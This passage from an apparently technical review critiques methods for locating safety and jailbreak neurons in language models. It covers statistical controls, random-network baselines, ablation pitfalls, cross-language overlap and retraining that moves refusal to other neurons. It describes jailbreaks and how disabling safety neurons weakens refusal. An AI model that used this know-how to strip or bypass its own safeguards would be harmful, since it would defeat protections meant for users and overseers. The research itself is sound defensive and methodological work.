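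*Tripwire* instead selects neurons with a series of statistical tests that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected neurons that were picked by chance. Without this control, testing each of Llama 3 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons at a 1% significance level would select about 4,600 even if none had anything to do with safety. The defence then sets the selected neurons to their average values on harmful requests, which triggers the refusal that the model learned in training. Across four models and four attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate to at most 2%.

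Setting neurons to the values they have on harmful requests is a more natural intervention than setting them to zero, particularly for neurons that can push in both directions. If a neuron goes from +2 on a refused request to −2 under a jailbreak, this intervention returns it to +2, while zeroing only brings it to 0. But the intervention would also work on a neuron that the jailbreak had not changed, if pushing it towards its average on harmful requests strengthened the refusal enough. Researchers would need to record the neurons' values during successful jailbreaks, before overwriting them, to find out whether the attack had changed them.

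## Controls and replication

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons returns some by chance, even with a strict significance threshold. Suppose a researcher compares how all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B respond to jailbreaks and to other prompts, and keeps a neuron only if chance would produce such a large difference at most once in 10,000 tests. Even if no neuron carried a signal, the search would return about 44. *Perturbation Probing* worked with 50 neurons, so a list of 44 would look like a normal result. To keep the risk of even one false entry below 5%, the researcher would need a threshold of about one in nine million.

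### Counting coordinates above a z-score

Published percentages can be hard to compare with chance. In *SoK*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) survey causal methods for studying jailbreaks and conclude from their own experiments that only 1–2% of neurons influence safety. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression (a linear probe that outputs a probability) to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then flagged every unit, meaning a coordinate of the residual stream, whose weight had an absolute z-score above 2.5. In Llama-2-7B, this flagged 77 of 4,096 units (1.88%) in layer 1 and 36 (0.88%) in layer 3.

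In a standard normal distribution, 1.24% of values are that far from zero, which would be about 51 coordinates per layer. One of the two layers has more than that and the other has fewer, so the flagged coordinates look a lot like noise. Whether they are noise depends on how Zhao, Li and Sun calculated z, and the paper mentions only "z-tests" on the weights, without a formula.

In a textbook z-test, z is the weight divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the weight would vary with new data. The 1.24% would then be the expected share of false positives. But the usual formula for standard errors does not work when a regression has more weights than examples, and this one had 4,096 weights and about 1,000 prompts.

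The alternative is to compare each weight with the others in its layer:

z_i = (w_i − w̄) / s,

where w̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in that layer. The plotted weights favour this reading, because the flagged ones start at about ±0.18, as they would with a single cut-off on the size of the weight. In that case, 1.24% is not an error rate. It is the share that any bell-shaped set of weights has in its tails, whether every coordinate matters or none does. Even for other shapes, at most 16% of the weights can lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from their mean (1/2.5², by Chebyshev's inequality). The method would therefore flag a small minority of "critical" units in any layer of any model, including one where the signal was evenly spread.

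The survey's other results do not settle the matter. Disabling the flagged coordinates weakened refusal, but the paper reports no comparison with disabling an equal number of random ones. Its "neuron-level" detector caught every jailbreak in the tests, but it uses the full classifiers' outputs, not just the flagged coordinates. A simple check would be to split the prompts in half and repeat the search on each half. Two random lists of 51 coordinates would usually share at most one, so a much larger overlap would show that the list is at least repeatable.

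### Testing the method on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar check to neural networks by running a method on a network that cannot contain the mechanism the method is meant to find.

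The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. A probe trained on the same random network also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible".

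To take this into account, the researchers compare the trained network with many randomised copies. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 randomised copies of the network. Only the middle layers significantly outperformed the randomised copies at labelling parts of speech. The other layers also contain information about grammar, but much of it is already present in the vectors that represent the words.

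A random network would be a useful control for jailbreak probes because jailbreak prompts often contain odd strings or long templates. The random network would probably preserve those features well enough for a probe to detect them. If its best 50 neurons detected jailbreaks almost as well as the best 50 in a trained network, the trained neurons might be responding to little more than the wording of the prompt.

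### Stronger controls for an optimised mask

Gan and colleagues used random coordinates as a control for JailNeurons, but this control is weak because only the JailNeurons came from an optimised search. A reader of the forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* raised a similar objection to a method that sorts neurons by gradient.

A better control would be an equally thorough search in a setting where the claimed mechanism is absent or should not matter. For JailNeurons, researchers could repeat the whole mask search in four ways.

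| New search | What it would mean if a mask of similar size worked as well |
|---|---|
| Towards an arbitrary word, on the same jailbreaks | Small masks can produce many outputs, so the small size of the set is unremarkable |
| Towards "Sorry", on harmless prompts | Small masks can make the model apologise without a jailbreak |
| Towards "Sorry", after a random rotation of the layer | The coordinate axes are not special |
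| Towards "Sorry", in the model before safety training | The effect does not require a safeguard that the jailbreak has bypassed |

The arbitrary word has to start with about the same probability as "Sorry". To raise a word's probability from one in a billion to 0.2, for example, the mask would have to lower the search's error term by 19, rather than the 5.3 needed for "Sorry". A mask for such an unlikely word would probably need more coordinates, even if "Sorry" were an ordinary word to the model. With 20 well-matched words, the formula above gives p = 1/21, or 0.048, if "Sorry" needs fewer coordinates than every one of them.

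In the search on harmless prompts, it matters which coordinates are selected as well as how many. If the search returned 40 of the 60 coordinates in the jailbreak list, most of that list would probably affect apologies in general. If it returned an equally short but quite different list, the jailbreak coordinates could still be specific to jailbreaks, but the shortness of their list would no longer be evidence for that.

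For the rotated search, an experimenter would rotate the layer's output, apply the mask and rotate the result back. A mask of 60 entries would then delete 60 perpendicular directions, each a mixture of all the original coordinates. Testing one fixed set of rotated directions would have the same weakness as the random control, so the experimenter needs to optimise a new mask for each rotation.

An untrained network is a less suitable control here than it is for probes, because it has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome and its replies are noise. The model before safety training is a closer comparison, since it can write coherent text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists another option, randomising only one block of the trained network, which tests whether a result depends on what that block has learned.

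### When switching off a unit misleads

Even a well-chosen control cannot fix an intervention that disturbs the model in unintended ways. Setting a coordinate to zero can do this, because zero is an unusual value for many coordinates. If a coordinate is normally near 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, setting it to zero moves it almost seven standard deviations from its average. Later layers may then receive an input unlike any they processed in training, and their response reveals little about what the coordinate normally does.

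Zeroing one coordinate can change the others because of the rescaling step before each block. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 50 and the other 4,095 have a size of 1. The root mean square is about 1.27. Zeroing the large coordinate lowers it to about 1, so the others are 27% larger after rescaling. Optimisation can select such a coordinate for the mask, whereas a random set of 60 would include it only 1.5% of the time. A few random sets could therefore look harmless even if the mask worked mainly by changing the scale of the other coordinates.

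Fixing a unit at its average often disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, but the average can be abnormal too. A neuron that is always at either 0 or 4 can have an average of 2, a value it never takes. Activation patching avoids this by copying a value from a real run, although that value may not fit with the other activations in the new run.

Patching along a direction can also activate a pathway that neither run uses, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out in 2023. Suppose a layer has two numbers, a and b. Jailbreaks and plain requests differ in a, but later layers ignore it. The model's refusal depends on b, which is zero in both runs. The jailbreak state (a, b) is (1, 0) and the plain state is (−1, 0). If an experimenter copies the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the plain run into the jailbreak run, the result is (0, −1). The model's reply may then change because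 b is no longer zero.

The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the diagonal between directions a and b carries the jailbreak signal, when a only carries the information and b only affects the reply. This could happen with a single coordinate of the residual stream, because the axes there are largely arbitrary. It could also happen with a few MLP neurons if neurons the experimenter leaves alone normally cancel part of their output.

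Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the "hydra effect". Suppose neuron A adds 3 to a refusal score, and neuron B adds 2 only when A is silent. Switching off A then lowers the score by only 1, a third of A's normal contribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a case of overdetermination, in which several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour. It recommends more varied interventions, such as exchanging activations between runs, because deletion alone often cannot distinguish these mechanisms.

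An ablation that restores a refusal may exaggerate a unit's role, and one that changes nothing may hide it. Recording how later units change during the intervention helps detect both problems. If their activations move far outside their normal range, the intervention has probably damaged the model, and if a previously quiet unit becomes active, it may be compensating for the ablated one.

### Two methods, two lists

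If only a small set of neurons carries a signal, different search methods should find roughly the same set. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, using rows of weight matrices as their units. In a gated MLP block, each row of W_gate or W_up belongs to one neuron, and zeroing either row sets that neuron's output to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the top rows found by one of their methods were from W_gate or W_up.

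They first tested whether each method could identify rows that the model does not need for ordinary text. They deleted the 30% of rows that a method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They also checked whether the method gave similar rankings with 8 and 128 text samples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after deletion |
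|---|---|---|
| Average size of the activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (size of weights times size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most repeatable rankings were by far the worst, because they consistently gave some of the lowest ranks to rows that the model needed. LRP, which passes credit for the output backwards through the layers, had the least stable ranking but did much better. IG, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, also did much better. A method may therefore pick out the same neurons on new data and still misidentify what they do.

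Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests more often. On requests about hate and crime, deleting the rows selected by LRP, IG or their combination raised refusal in Llama-3.1-8B to between 82% and 95%, while refusal of the matched harmless requests stayed at or below 8%. To check whether the choice of rows mattered, the researchers deleted equal numbers of random rows from the same layers as the LRP set. The model refused 93% of crime prompts with the LRP rows deleted and 26% with the random rows deleted. For hate prompts, the figures were 81% and 27%.

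The unedited model refused 49% of the hate prompts, so deleting the selected rows raised refusal by about 32 percentage points. The gap between deleting selected rows and deleting random rows was larger, at 54 points, partly because the random deletions damaged the model. The gaps were also large for medical and legal requests, but the researchers had to delete about a tenth of all rows, which ruined the model's general abilities.

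Deletion on this scale could push a model outside its normal range. Eswar and colleagues argue that their comparisons cancel out any general disruption, since both sets contain the same number of rows. That may not be quite right, because deleting rows with large outputs can disrupt the model more than deleting the same number of weak ones. Perplexity gives stronger evidence that the model had not simply broken, since it rose by only 2 to 4 points in the hate and crime experiments. But the model did get worse at arithmetic problems, and refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a difficult set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

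LRP and IG both made the model refuse, but they selected largely different rows. The intersection over union of their top 1% lists was 3–6% across four models, which means that lists of equal length shared about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows, compared with one by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods may have found different stages of one process, since LRP favoured late layers and IG early ones. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-8B, where both methods favoured early layers but still selected largely different rows.

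Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets are sufficient, and they do not claim that any set is necessary or unique. They did not test jailbreaks in this way, but studies that do could face the same problem. If one method returns 60 jailbreak coordinates, a second might return 55 others that work just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this situation report the whole range of explanations that fit the evidence, not just the one their method returned.

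The neurons a search finds also depend on the type of harm. With LRP on Qwen3-8B, the sets for hate and crime had an intersection over union of 0.45, and the sets for medical and legal requests had 0.29. When a set from the first pair was compared with one from the second, the value was at most 0.13. Repeating a search on prompts about the same kind of harm could therefore make a list of neurons look more general than it is.

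### The same request in another language

Translating a request changes its tokens but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of whether neurons respond to harm or to wording. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues described the safety neurons they found as specific to each language. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found a set that several languages share. Both results can be true, because two sets of neurons can be mostly different and still overlap far more than chance predicts. For example, if two languages each had 1,000 safety neurons, 0.3% of all neurons, and shared 200 of them, most would still be specific to one language, but chance would predict only about three shared neurons.

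Zhang, Xie and colleagues searched the attention blocks of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in English and six other languages, including Korean, Bengali and Nepali. For each language, they listed the top 3% of units on jailbreak prompts that the models had refused, leaving out any that were also in the top 3% on ordinary prompts. They called a unit shared if it was on both the English list and another language's list.

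The shared units made up less than 0.3% of the total, which the researchers call remarkably sparse. But the two top 3% lists overlapped by more than 90%, so removing the overlap left less than 0.3% of all units before any comparison between languages. A different cut-off would have given a different percentage.

Disabling the shared units weakened refusal in the other languages more than disabling random units did, which is evidence that the shared units matter. The paper's figures show considerably less damage than from disabling each language's full set, although the paper calls the damage comparable. The remaining units on each list probably do more than handle the "surface-level linguistic features" that the researchers attribute to them.

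Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) looked at MLP neurons instead in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. Their lists of safety neurons overlapped more among languages with plenty of training data than among those with little. Strengthening the English safety neurons made replies safer in several languages, though by widely varying amounts. This fits the results from the attention blocks, where languages that shared more units with English were also harder to attack.

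The correlation does not show that sharing neurons makes a language safer. If a model understands Nepali poorly, it may miss the harm in a Nepali request, and its activations may be too noisy for a search to find the usual neurons. More training data could reduce both problems. The experiments that strengthened English neurons are better evidence of a common mechanism, though strengthening a neuron that promotes refusal would produce the same result even if the neuron did not recognise harm in either language.

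### Moving safety to other neurons

The studies so far look for where a signal is located in a finished model, while two studies from 2026 try to change its location. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose SafeNeuron, which finds a model's safety neurons and freezes them while training the model to prefer safe replies, so the training can only change other parts of the model. The resulting models were much more robust to attacks that disable safety neurons.

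Frozen neurons remain active, so the model can still rely on them during training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) switch them off in *Addition by Subtraction*.

1. They rank the model's safety neurons by how differently each responds to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts.
2. They freeze all of these neurons and switch off the highest-ranked ones.
3. They train the rest of the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and switch off more of the ranked neurons at regular intervals.
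4. By the end, every neuron on the original list is off, and the model has to refuse without them.
5. They switch all the neurons back on.

Starting with the most important neurons matters because otherwise the model would keep refusing and have little to learn. Switching off everything at once removes most of the model's safety and some of its general ability before training begins.

To test the result, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched the retrained model for safety neurons again and disabled the ones they found. They scored the replies from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). For Gemma-2-2B, they also compared several versions of the training.

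| Neurons switched off during training | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.71 |
| None | 0.52 |
| Random neurons, in stages | 0.50 |
| Safety neurons, all at once | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons, in stages | 0.23 |

In the control, switching off randomly chosen neurons adds almost nothing to the improvement from ordinary preference training, so the ranked list does contain neurons that mattered to the original model. Ordinary training accounts for about 40% of the total improvement, and the rest depends on which neurons the researchers switch off and when.

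The retrained models also resisted jailbreak prompts better, although their training included no such prompts. Across four models and ten kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. The paper doesn't report how the version with random neurons performed on these prompts, so the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than the change in location.

Safety also may not have become more spread out. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not measure this directly, because methods for finding safety neurons are imperfect. The new safeguards could depend on a small group of neurons that the search misses. The model could also be refusing more strongly than before. In the earlier example, ten neurons each add 1 to a refusal score, and the threshold is 9.5. If training raises each contribution to 2, the model can lose five neurons and still refuse,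 even though the score still comes from the same ten neurons.

The retrained models can refuse without the neurons that the first search identified. The location of a safeguard therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model, and a list of neurons from one version may be out of date in the next. The same could be true of a jailbreak signal, since an attack has to get past each version's safeguards.

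The experiment also illustrates why successful training or editing at some location does not confirm that a behaviour was there before. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko built refusal into parts of the model that they had chosen because the main safety neurons were elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues had found something similar for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores the activations of one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the right answer. They could change a fact by editing layers that causal tracing had not identified, and its results barely predicted which layer would be best to edit.

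The tracing may still be correct, because a layer can carry a fact to the output while an edit to another layer overrides it.
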